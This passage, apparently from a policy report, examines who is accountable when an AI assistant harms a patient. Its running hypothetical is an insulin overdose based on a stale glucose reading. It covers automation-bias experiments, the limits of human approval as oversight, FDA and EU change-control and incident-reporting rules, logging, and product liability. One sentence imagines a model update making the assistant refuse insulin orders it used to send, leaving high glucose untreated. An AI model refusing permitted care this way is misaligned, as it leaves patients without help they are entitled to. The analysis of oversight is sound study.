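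Article 14 of the EU's AI Act has a similar list. As Khan and Saeed summarise it, clinicians and other users must be able to understand, question, override or suspend a high-risk system's decisions. Article 14 also mentions "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's recommendations. The Act's high-risk rules, including Article 14, do not yet apply to medical devices.

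Without these conditions, an approval shows little more than that somebody pressed a button. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about nurses. Having a nurse at the end of a workflow does not show that the review was informed, timely or independent, or that the nurse could have interrupted the system. The paper examined 28 reports and found none that had tested who is accountable for an AI error or how patients get redress.

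### How often people catch wrong advice

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the bedtime order. In a mock intensive care unit, 38 physicians treated six simulated patients with sepsis. Each physician chose hourly doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, saw a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI system, and chose again. The researchers had written the recommendations and made two of the six dangerous. They then asked each physician whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

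The physicians stopped 83% of the dangerous doses and 29% of the safe ones. The 92% given for dangerous doses in the paper's abstract includes physicians who only asked for a senior opinion. So about one dangerous dose in six would have gone ahead unless a colleague stepped in.

Those conditions made dangerous recommendations easier to catch, because the physicians had no time pressure, a third of the recommendations were dangerous, and the dangerous ones were extreme doses. A dangerous order of ordinary size, like the one for 6 units of insulin, would be harder to spot. The half of the physicians who wore working eye trackers looked more at the AI's screen after a dangerous recommendation, but not more at the patient's monitor or chart. Someone who checks an order that way is unlikely to notice that it was based on an old reading.

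People do much worse when approval is a routine task. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, epocrates reports, and depending on the error, 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to correct it adequately. All but one sent at least one reply containing an error, according to Medical Economics. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

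Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by an AI's wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

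Training in the use of AI doesn't solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The group whose recommendations were unaltered scored 84.9%, and the group whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3%. These scores cover all six cases, so the effect in the three altered ones was probably larger.

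*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested how time pressure affects experts working with AI. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with AI. The AI improved their accuracy overall, but about 7% of the time it led an expert to abandon a correct estimate for a wrong one. A time limit did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. In insulin dosing, the size of an error can matter more than how often errors happen.

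The one large experiment with nurses involved more than 450 nursing students but only 12 licensed nurses, according to TDAI, a data institute at Ohio State University. Participants assessed ten past cases with three AI tools, judging remotely which patients were heading for an emergency. AONL's *Study offers insights on using AI in health care* reports that accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%, while inaccurate ones lowered it sharply.

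There is also evidence that doctors can improve on poor advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), 228 American critical care physicians received recommendations from an AI system that performed badly in complex cases. Those who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the system. The researchers think weak advice prompted the physicians to reconsider their own assessment.

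The results are probably mixed partly because some advice is easier to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, reports that users defer more to an AI when its output is harder to confirm independently. It also reports that explanations don't reliably help and can increase trust in a wrong recommendation. For the bedtime order, a line reading "glucose measured 48 minutes ago" would probably be more useful than a paragraph of the assistant's reasoning.

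Holding people accountable for their approvals may also make them more careful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. But even if the woman were more careful, she would still not see a fact that her screen left out.

### Approving, supervising and leaving alone

A person can approve each act before it happens, supervise many acts with the power to intervene, or leave the system to work alone. The bedtime request could involve all three. At first the woman approves every dose. If company A's app offers an "always allow" button and she presses it, she becomes a supervisor who can watch the doses and stop them until she falls asleep, after which the system works alone.

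Rosbach and colleagues explain that people who use automation make errors of commission, when they accept a wrong output, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem that the system failed to flag. Supervisors are more prone to errors of omission than approvers are. In Li and colleagues' simulated insulin leak, for example, a person who only reviewed the model's orders would have seen a series of plausible doses.

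Leaving a system unsupervised can be reasonable. Certified insulin controllers adjust background insulin through the night, and no one expects the wearer to wake up and check. This is acceptable because a manufacturer has tested the controller for that purpose and answers for it. But if A never offered its assistant for controlling insulin, no manufacturer has tested the assistant to do so unsupervised or answers for that use.

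Some doctors argue that human approval will soon do more harm than good. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes an August essay in *JAMA* by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors. They cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which adding a human lowered performance wherever the AI alone was better than the human alone. They also cite a 2023 trial in which people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days when physicians made the adjustments.

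Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, who co-wrote the essay, have a financial interest in the question. Neal runs the company Curai Health, and Vinod has invested in it and in OpenAI. The essay's argument still has some force, because refusing a good order can also hurt a patient, and the physicians in Festor and colleagues' study would have stopped 29% of the safe doses. But the argument applies only to tasks where the AI has proved better than people, and nobody has shown that a general assistant is better at controlling a patient's pump. Even if somebody did, removing the approver would take away a poor safeguard without deciding who is accountable for the remaining errors.

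### The nearest human

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the approver to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human in an automated system may absorb the blame, protecting the reputation of the technology and its makers, even though she had little control over what happened.

One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots made serious mistakes and stalled the aircraft. But the automation had left them with little practice in flying by hand at high altitude, then returned control to them in an emergency.

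The bedtime approval could work the same way. A's records would show the order, the screen and the tap, but might not show that the reading's age was missing. In a hospital, the approver could also lose their licence. Physicians remain accountable to state licensing boards even when they rely on an AI agent, according to the lawyer James Hennessy in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (2026), and courts have not yet settled who is liable when the agent's advice causes harm.

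Some approvers are still responsible under Elish's argument. If the screen had shown a glucose reading from two hours earlier in large red type and the woman had approved the dose anyway, she would bear some responsibility. The comparison fits best when a company designs an approval step that it knows people cannot perform well.

### Whether there is a gap

If blaming the approver is unfair, there may be nobody who deserves the blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias made this argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He held that a person is responsible for what a machine does only if she knows enough about how it will behave and can control it. The maker of an ordinary machine meets that condition because she wrote the rules it follows. A machine that learns may act on rules that nobody wrote and nobody can predict, so neither its maker nor its operator has enough control to be fairly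 blamed. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harms they cause.

B's model only partly fits this description. Matthias was mainly concerned with machines that keep learning while people use them. A language model usually stays the same between updates, so B and A can test each version before patients use it. They can't test every combination of instructions, readings and requests, but they could have tested how the new version handles old glucose values, so someone could have foreseen that error.

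Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci think that the debate has concentrated too much on blame. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), they separate four problems, which can occur independently and have legal and organisational causes as well as technical ones. The last column applies them to the invented overdose:

| Gap | What is missing | In the bedtime overdose |
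|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame for the harm | Each party may have acted reasonably given what it knew |
| Moral accountability | A person who can understand and explain what happened | The woman can't explain why the assistant chose 6 units, and A may not be able to either |
| Public accountability | A public body's ability to explain its decisions to citizens | None at home, but a public hospital using the assistant could have this gap |
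| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm, and are able and motivated to carry it out | Nobody took on the task of checking how the assistant handles old readings |

An approval button addresses only the first of these, and does so badly. It provides someone to blame but doesn't help anyone explain the dose, and it may weaken active responsibility if A's engineers assume that the user will catch their mistakes. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend designing the whole system, including its organisation, to respond to the relevant human reasons. They also recommend that the design ensure at least one person understands both what the system can do and their own responsibility for it.

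A common reply is that learning machines create no new gap, because people choose to build and use them. Deborah Johnson argues in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether a gap appears depends on human choices, not on how complex the technology is. If engineers release a machine they can't control, they can be held responsible for releasing it. Similarly, a dog's owner can't predict every bite but may still be at fault for letting the dog loose near children.

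This argument answers Matthias well when one party makes an informed choice. A company that sold an assistant for insulin without testing it on old readings would clearly be at fault. The argument works less well when several parties each make a small choice. B offered a model for general use, A built a general assistant, C published a connector, and the patient, who knew the least about the danger, created it by choosing to join them together.

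Taking a risk is also different from deserving blame for the result. Suppose A had tested its assistant thoroughly, limited its doses and warned users honestly, and a rare error still harmed someone. Perhaps nobody would deserve blame, just as nobody may be to blame when a properly tested medicine causes a rare reaction. That would be a familiar kind of culpability gap, which is manageable in medicine because the drug's manufacturer still has to investigate and report the reaction.

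Responsibility can therefore be a role that someone accepts in advance, whether or not they could have predicted the particular error. The complaint-handling plans that the FDA requires for insulin controllers work this way. This seems the better answer to Matthias, and it suggests that the difficulty with a general assistant comes less from machine learning than from companies not accepting the role. But assigning someone the role is fair only if they have the means to perform it. A contract that makes the patient responsible for "verifying all outputs" also assigns responsibility in advance, and it creates the crumple zone that Elish describes.

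### What the word "agentic" does to responsibility

How companies describe their products can make the roles harder to assign. For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people who develop, introduce or use AI in American healthcare what "agentic" meant and how independently current systems worked. They held the interviews between August and December 2025.

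The answers differed by profession. Developers tended to describe systems that plan, remember and use tools. Clinicians and the people who install the systems in hospitals thought of a workflow with fixed steps. A professor of medicine called the term "kind of a buzzword", and an ethics fellow would not apply it to most current products. One researcher described the systems in clinical use as "0% autonomous", and nearly everyone agreed that they still needed human oversight.

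Aránguiz Dias and colleagues argue that this confusion lets each group place responsibility elsewhere. Developers can call the system a tool that the clinician controls, while hospitals can point to marketing that promised an autonomous agent. Clinicians remain answerable whether or not they follow the advice. They call this an "accountability vacuum", building on earlier work by Habli and colleagues, who argued that nobody involved in AI-assisted care fully meets the traditional conditions for moral accountability.

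The interviews are better evidence of the confusion than of its consequences. The researchers did not follow any incident to see who took the blame, and they interviewed few frontline clinicians and hardly any patients or regulators. Still, company A could easily use both descriptions, advertising an agent that "handles it for you" and then, after an overdose, calling it a tool that the user controls. The paper recommends that companies disclose how much autonomy a system has in use as well as in its marketing, which would at least make it harder to switch between the two descriptions.

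### One nurse and twelve patients

Suppose a hospital night nurse looks after twelve patients, each with an infusion pump. An AI assistant reads their monitors and proposes changes to the pump settings, and the nurse must approve each one. At four in the morning, she approves a higher opioid dose for a patient whose breathing has slowed. The assistant based its proposal on a reading taken before the breathing slowed, and the patient stops breathing after the dose increases.

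If the assistant proposes one change per patient per hour, a clinician with twelve patients has twelve approvals an hour, or 144 in a twelve-hour shift. Festor and colleagues allowed about seven minutes for each simulated patient. At that pace, each hour's approvals would take her 84 minutes, not counting her other work. She already knows her patients, so she would be faster, but she could not give each order the same attention.

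Suppose also that one order in a hundred is dangerous and that she performs as well as the physicians in that study. She would let through one dangerous order about every four shifts and stop around 41 safe orders every shift. No ward could work like that for long, so she would learn to approve more readily and probably miss more dangerous orders.

Someone who accepts Matthias's argument could conclude that no one is to blame here. The nurse could not see that the reading was old, B could not foresee this exact failure, and the hospital relied on a product that usually worked. On Johnson's view, the hospital can be held accountable for connecting the assistant to the pumps, giving one nurse twelve patients, and making her approval the main safeguard despite published evidence that people often miss errors in this kind of work. Johnson's argument is stronger, at least against the hospital.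 It has less force against A if A never offered the assistant for infusion pumps and didn't know about the ward.

The nurse keeps some responsibility. El Arab and colleagues cite the International Council of Nurses, which holds nurses personally accountable for their practice, including their judgement in accepting and delegating tasks. If she approved the opioid beside a patient who was visibly struggling to breathe, she would be at fault whatever the screen showed. She can reasonably answer for what she can check at the bedside, such as whether the pump is connected to the right patient. The hospital should answer for her workload, and whoever supplies the dosing function should answer for the calculation and the age of the data. If no company will accept that last duty, the hospital has to accept it or not let the assistant control the pumps.

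The hospital could also ask the nurse to approve fewer changes. A doctor might set a safe range for each infusion at the start of the night, and she would review only changes outside it. With five approvals a shift instead of 144, she could go to the bedside each time. But the assistant would then make the other changes unsupervised, and a dose within the range could still be wrong for a patient whose breathing had slowed.

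## Model updates, logs and incident reports

Shortly before the hypothetical overdose, company B updated the assistant's model, but the patient's pump did not change. Device law handles changes by requiring an assessment of a particular product design, and failures by requiring the manufacturer to investigate and report them. Both methods need a manufacturer that controls the product and knows when it changes. Companies A, B and C each control part of the assistant, and none of them has to tell company D, the pump's manufacturer, about a change.

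### Changes the pump maker cannot see

An assessment covers the version of a device that the manufacturer tested and described. In the United States, the manufacturer of a cleared device must judge whether a planned change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If it could, the manufacturer normally needs a new clearance before making the change. In Europe, the AI Act will require a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Khan and Saeed would count as substantial any retraining that alters the clinically relevant performance recorded in a device's technical documentation. They add that the MDR has no direct equivalent and leaves changes mainly to quality systems and notified bodies.

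An assistant can change in more ways than a pump can. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* lists several parts that can change: the underlying model, prompts, methods of retrieving information, guardrails, the logic that coordinates the steps, and the user interface. A model from another company can affect what the product refuses to do and how it formats its output, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026).

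Small changes like these could matter a great deal to the woman in the example. B might make its model more cautious, so that it refuses insulin orders it used to send and her high glucose goes untreated all night. A might shorten its standing instructions and drop the sentence about checking how old a reading is. C might release a connector that rounds times to the nearest hour. In each case, D's pump would receive an ordinary command or none, and D's certificate would remain valid.

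A can reduce the problem by asking B for a fixed, dated version of the model, which suppliers often offer. But suppliers eventually retire old versions, and a fixed model doesn't prevent changes to the instructions or the connector.

### Predetermined change control plans

The FDA can approve some changes to an AI-enabled device in advance. A manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application for each one. The FDA's recommendations for these plans are in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which it reissued in August 2025.

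A plan has three parts. The first describes the specific changes. The second, the modification protocol, explains how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate its performance and release the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and the manufacturer's measures to control those risks. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) notes that a plan should cover only a limited number of specific modifications. Every change must stay within the device's intended use. According to Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the manufacturer needs a new submission to make a change that falls outside the plan or fails the plan's acceptance criteria.

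Suppose A sold a certified insulin controller and trained its own model for predicting glucose after meals. Its plan could allow A to retrain that model on new meal data. Before each release, A would run the new version through 10,000 simulated nights that it had not used for training. The new version would have to cause no more severe lows than the old one and send no orders based on readings more than ten minutes old. A would then release it to a few users first and keep the old version ready in case of trouble. (The numbers are invented.)

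The plan works because A decides what to change, chooses the training data and sets the release date. If the controller runs on B's model, B makes those decisions. A can't describe a specific change that B has not announced, and a plan that allowed "any newer model from B" would hardly be specific. B also may not know how its general improvements will affect insulin dosing.

A might propose a narrower version that would let it replace one named model with its successor if the successor passed every test. This would shift the emphasis from how B changed the model to how the finished controller behaves. That is sensible for a product with one declared purpose, but the FDA has not settled whether such a description would be specific enough. A would also need a contract guaranteeing it notice of the update and enough time with both versions to run the tests.

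The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper asks how manufacturers should detect and evaluate changes to another company's model. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the options range from recording a change in the manufacturer's quality system to getting FDA authorisation first. The FDA paper also raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty at authorisation in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, including periodic repeats of the original tests. These could catch a silent update, but only if A ran them often; a monthly test would not have caught an update that B released that evening. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says the discussion paper is for discussion only and does not change policy.

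Europe's AI Act has a similar exception for changes that the provider defined in advance and documented at the first assessment, but it doesn't specify how much detail the provider must give. Khan and Saeed work through a case in which an outside supplier retrains the model behind a medical triage chatbot. They would treat the update as a substantial modification, retest the product against its earlier performance, inform the notified body and return to the last validated version in the meantime. Returning to that version is possible only if the supplier still offers it. They also cite a study that found few change control plans among the machine-learning devices the FDA authorised in 2024, so even manufacturers that control their own models have made limited use of such plans.

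None of this applies to a general assistant that is not a medical device. A submits no application that could include a plan, and D's plan can cover only changes to D's pump.

### Reporting the overdose in the United States

Suppose the woman loses consciousness and an ambulance crew saves her life. Her injury is "serious" under 21 CFR Part 803, the US rule on incident reports, because it was life-threatening, even though she recovered. The next day, her husband phones D.

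D "becomes aware" of the event as soon as any employee learns enough to suggest that it is reportable, so the reporting period can begin with a call to a sales representative. According to eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, D must investigate the event and evaluate its cause. It must report to the FDA within 30 calendar days if the information reasonably suggests that its pump "may have caused or contributed to" the injury. The deadline is five work days if the event requires action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public, or if the FDA has asked in writing for faster reports.

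D may have to report an injury even if the pump worked. FDA's *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016) explains that a device can contribute to an injury without malfunctioning, including through user error. In a similar case from the guidance, someone uses a device with another company's component despite a warning on the device's label that the two are incompatible. A resulting serious injury is reportable, but not as a malfunction.

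D could decide not to report if a qualified person, such as a doctor or biomedical engineer, could reasonably conclude that the pump did not contribute to the injury. That would be hard to argue when the pump delivered the insulin. Company E, which makes the sensor, must decide separately whether to report on its own product once it learns of the event.

Whether A or C must report depends on whether its software is legally a device. Part 803 covers makers of accessories, and manufacturers that fail to register must still report. If a manufacturing site has no registration number, the FDA assigns it a temporary one for reporting, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2017). But if A maintains that its assistant is not a device, it will not expect to report anything. A report is not an admission that a product caused the harm, but filing one would still be awkward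 for A, because it would be filing as a device manufacturer while denying that it is one.

The FDA will probably receive one report about a pump that worked as designed and none from the company whose software chose the dose. If D mistakenly receives a report about another manufacturer's device, it must forward it to the FDA with a letter saying it doesn't make that device. This rule doesn't apply to the assistant if the assistant is not a device, and the FDA may then learn of the assistant only from D's description of the event.

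Hospitals also have reporting duties. If the patient in the earlier night nurse example died after the opioid pump's dose increased, the hospital would have to tell both the FDA and the pump's manufacturer within ten work days. For a serious injury, it would normally tell only the manufacturer, according to the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*. Patients can report to the FDA voluntarily.

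### Reporting in Europe

European deadlines are shorter, but D may have a better argument that it has nothing to report. Under the MDR, an "incident" means a malfunction or a deterioration in a device's performance, a use error caused by its ergonomic features, inadequate information from the manufacturer, or an undesirable side effect. A pump that correctly delivers the dose it is commanded to deliver does not clearly fit any of these. The strongest argument for reporting may be that D's instructions failed to warn against connecting an assistant. A manufacturer that is unsure whether an incident is reportable must still report it on time.

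| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline after learning of the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device manufacturer | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it recurred | FDA | 30 calendar days, or 5 work days in urgent cases or at the FDA's request |
| US hospital | Death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 work days |
| US hospital | Serious injury | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 work days |
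| EU device manufacturer (MDR, Article 87) | Serious incident | National authority | 15 days; 10 for a death or unexpected serious deterioration; 2 for a serious public health threat |
| Provider of a high-risk AI system (AI Act, Article 73) | Serious incident | National authority | Generally 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
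| Maker of a general-purpose model with systemic risk (AI Act, Article 55) | Serious incident | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |

Article 73 of the AI Act would add little for medical devices. If a high-risk AI system is itself a medical device or a safety component of one, its provider reports only breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights under Article 73, and reports injuries under the MDR. The rules that make such systems high-risk do not apply until August 2028.

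If B's model is among the most capable ones, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", B must track and report serious incidents whether or not anyone intended the model for medical use. B could then be the only company behind the assistant with a duty to report. But B would first have to find out about the overdose, and the family phoned D rather than B.

### What incident reports leave out

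Reports on certified AI devices often lack the detail needed to show what the AI did. Handley, Krevat and colleagues reviewed 429 reports about AI-enabled devices in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024). They judged that 108 of the events might have involved the AI. Another 148 reports, about a third of the total, had too little information to tell.

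*More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) analysed 266 reports of events involving machine-learning devices. Problems with the data going into the device contributed to 82% of the events, and the bedtime overdose also involves bad input data. Mistakes in using the device accounted for only 7% of events, but were about four times as likely to harm someone as problems with the device itself.

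In all these reports, the device's manufacturer had to investigate what happened. A report on the overdose would probably be less informative, because D knows its pump well but little about the assistant. Someone searching the FDA's database for AI failures might not find it, because D would file it under insulin pumps.

### The records needed to reconstruct a wrong command

Investigators would need records from every company in the chain:

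| Record | Who probably holds it | Duty to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose readings and their times | E, in the sensor's app or online account | The FDA's special controls for the sensor require no event log |
| The data the connector passed on | C's software, perhaps only on the patient's phone | None under device law unless the connector is a device |
| The model version that ran | B, and A if it recorded the version | None under device law for a general assistant |
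| A's instructions and the tool call | A | None under device law for a general assistant |
| The approval screen and the patient's tap | A | None under device law for a general assistant |
| The command received and the dose delivered | D's pump | The pump must log both if the FDA cleared it for outside controllers |

Article 12 of the AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep automatic logs. Khan and Saeed expect logs for medical AI to cover model versions, inputs, outputs, times, user actions and overrides, which is most of what the table lists. Providers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. These requirements do not apply to a general assistant that is not high-risk.

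American manufacturers must keep their files on an event for two years or for the device's expected life, whichever is longer, and the FDA can inspect and copy them. D must report what it can learn from the person who reported the event, from its own records and from testing the pump. This duty does not give D a right to A's records. In a lawsuit, a court might order A to disclose them, but D's report is due within 30 days.

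The patient may be the easiest source. She can show D her conversation with the assistant. European data protection law also entitles her to a copy of the personal data A holds about her, normally within a month, though that copy might not include A's standing instructions or the model version.

Suppose E's records show a last reading at 21:50 and D's log shows the order for 6 units arriving at 22:38, when the reading was 48 minutes old. Without a copy of the message that C's connector passed on, investigators can't tell whether the connector left out the reading's time or the assistant ignored it.

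If the assistant ignored the time of the reading, they would still need to know whether B's update caused this. They could give the old and new models the same instructions and data 100 times each, since a single run might differ by chance. If the old model rejected the stale reading 99 times and the new one only 60 times, the update would be the likely cause. A could argue that B had made the model worse, and B could reply that A should have tested the new version before using it. The comparison is possible only while B can still run both versions, so A's contract would need to have required B to keep them available before the overdose happened.

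## Who is liable when a patient is harmed

Suppose the woman survived the bedtime overdose, spent a week in hospital and could not work for two months. Logs and incident reports may explain what happened, but to recover her losses she has to claim compensation from someone. Under both American and European law, her two main options are to claim that a product was defective or that a person or organisation was at fault. Neither claim requires the assistant to be a medical device, so Company A could have to pay her even if it won every argument about intended use.

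### What the injured person must prove

In a product liability claim, the patient generally has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. In a fault claim, she must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, fell short of what a reasonably careful person or company would have done, and that this failure caused the damage.

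If A tested its assistant on thousands of old glucose readings and a rare error still got through, a fault claim might fail because A was careful, even though the assistant could still be defective. But if a hospital connects a properly working assistant to the wrong patient's pump, there may be no defective product, and the patient's claim depends on showing that the hospital was negligent.

Fault claims against doctors and nurses are usually malpractice claims. The patient must show that her treatment departed from the standard of care, which is roughly what competent colleagues would have done. In *Legal and ethical reflections on the use of artificial intelligence*, Prunoiu, Juverdeanu and colleagues (2026) expect liability to depend on how independently the software works, though they acknowledge that the question is unsettled. A doctor who approves a decision-support tool's output risks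 liability for it, while the developer would probably be liable for injuries caused by a software defect during autonomous surgery. The bedtime order falls between these two cases because the assistant chose the dose and a patient approved it.

### Europe's new product liability law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a product liability directive from 1985. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, which the Union corrected in May.

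Under the new Directive, software is a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and whether or not customers pay for it. The developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside commercial activity.

If its assistant only displayed a dose, A could argue that it supplied information, which is not a product. In *VI v Krone* (2021), the Court of Justice held under the old directive that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper defective. A column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A could compare its assistant's answer to that column, but the comparison is much weaker if the assistant orders the dose, because the Directive's recitals recognise that software can cause damage "through its execution".

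A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how the manufacturer presents the product, its reasonably foreseeable use, and the foreseeable effects of other products that people connect to it. Foreseeable use can include misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. Saying nothing about insulin pumps therefore protects A less here than under the MDR, where intended purpose depends on A's own claims.

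The manufacturer of a finished product is also liable for defective components that it integrated or consented to others integrating, and so is the component's maker. A component can be a "related service", which is a digital service that the product needs for one of its functions. The recitals give voice assistants that control products as an example. If company D sold its pump with A's assistant as the voice control, D would be liable for the assistant's defects as well as the pump's. But D does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible, recommending certain brands or not prohibiting it, so an open interface does not by itself make D liable for an assistant's defects.

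Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service commercially, becomes the manufacturer of the modified product. Unless product safety law sets its own threshold, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

- It changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee.
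- It creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or increases the risk.

A software update can qualify, and the recitals treat the product as newly on the market when it is updated. An assistant that A launched in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules after a large enough model update, while a pump sold the same year would normally stay under the old ones.

The woman can claim for physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, including lost income and medical costs, and national law may not cap the amount. The Directive excludes financial loss that doesn't result from such harm. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves its clients to bear the losses its AI agent causes. Under the Directive, a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable for injuries the agent causes, but not for money the agent loses.

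### Getting evidence from the companies

The companies hold most of the records the woman needs. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court must order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. A may have to compile new documents from its records. The court can protect A's trade secrets by restricting who sees them.

If A fails to disclose what the court orders, the court presumes that the assistant was defective. But the Directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. She therefore has a practical reason to sue B as well as A, because B may have the only records of how it tested the new model.

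The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use or violated a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. A missing log can count as a violation only if the law required the log, and device law doesn't require one for a general assistant.

Another presumption, which could help her more, applies if proving the defect or its causal link to her injury remains excessively difficult after disclosure. She then only has to show that the defect or link is likely. The recitals mention machine learning as a possible cause of such difficulty, and she does not have to explain how the model works internally.

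If experts reran the bedtime request and found that B's new model acted on old readings far more often than the previous version, that would probably be enough for the presumption, even if nobody could explain why. A could still rebut it, for example by showing that the experts used different instructions from those in place that night.

### National laws and the withdrawn AI proposal

The Directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in late summer that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished theirs. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken initial steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany then passed its law on 8 October and published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). On 4 December Austria still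 had only a ministry draft.

In a country that misses the deadline, the woman generally cannot rely on the Directive against a private company. Courts there must still interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they can. She might also be able to sue the state for failing to act, but that would be a separate and probably slow lawsuit.

National rules can also differ on the development risk defence, which frees a manufacturer from liability if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence and that Germany will keep it, except for genetic engineering products. The defence would not help A much, because A could have discovered the error by testing the assistant with an old reading.

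National law still largely governs fault claims. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made evidence easier to obtain and causation easier to prove in some fault claims, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. In October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules, and a leading centre-right member answered that the AI Act already provided a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

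The AI Act does not give an injured patient a claim for compensation, so it is a poor replacement for the withdrawn proposal for an AI Liability Directive. The withdrawal matters most to patients who need to sue a hospital for negligence, because the presumptions in the new Product Liability Directive apply only to defective products.

### American product liability law

American product liability is mostly state law. A claimant can usually allege that a particular item differed from its intended design, that the design was unsafe, or that the warnings were inadequate. Design and warning claims matter most for software, since every user of a version normally gets the same code.

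Many states require proof that the company could have used a reasonable alternative design. For the bedtime order, an obvious alternative would be to check that the glucose reading is recent. Other states test whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, or combine the two tests. American claimants can demand documents from defendants and subpoena other companies, but they do not get the Directive's presumption for technically complex cases.

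Courts have not settled whether an AI assistant is a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that an algorithm New Jersey used in pretrial release decisions was not a product under that state's law. It reasoned partly that information and recommendations are not products. But in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The judge also let a claim proceed against Google as the alleged maker of a component. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court ruled on the question.

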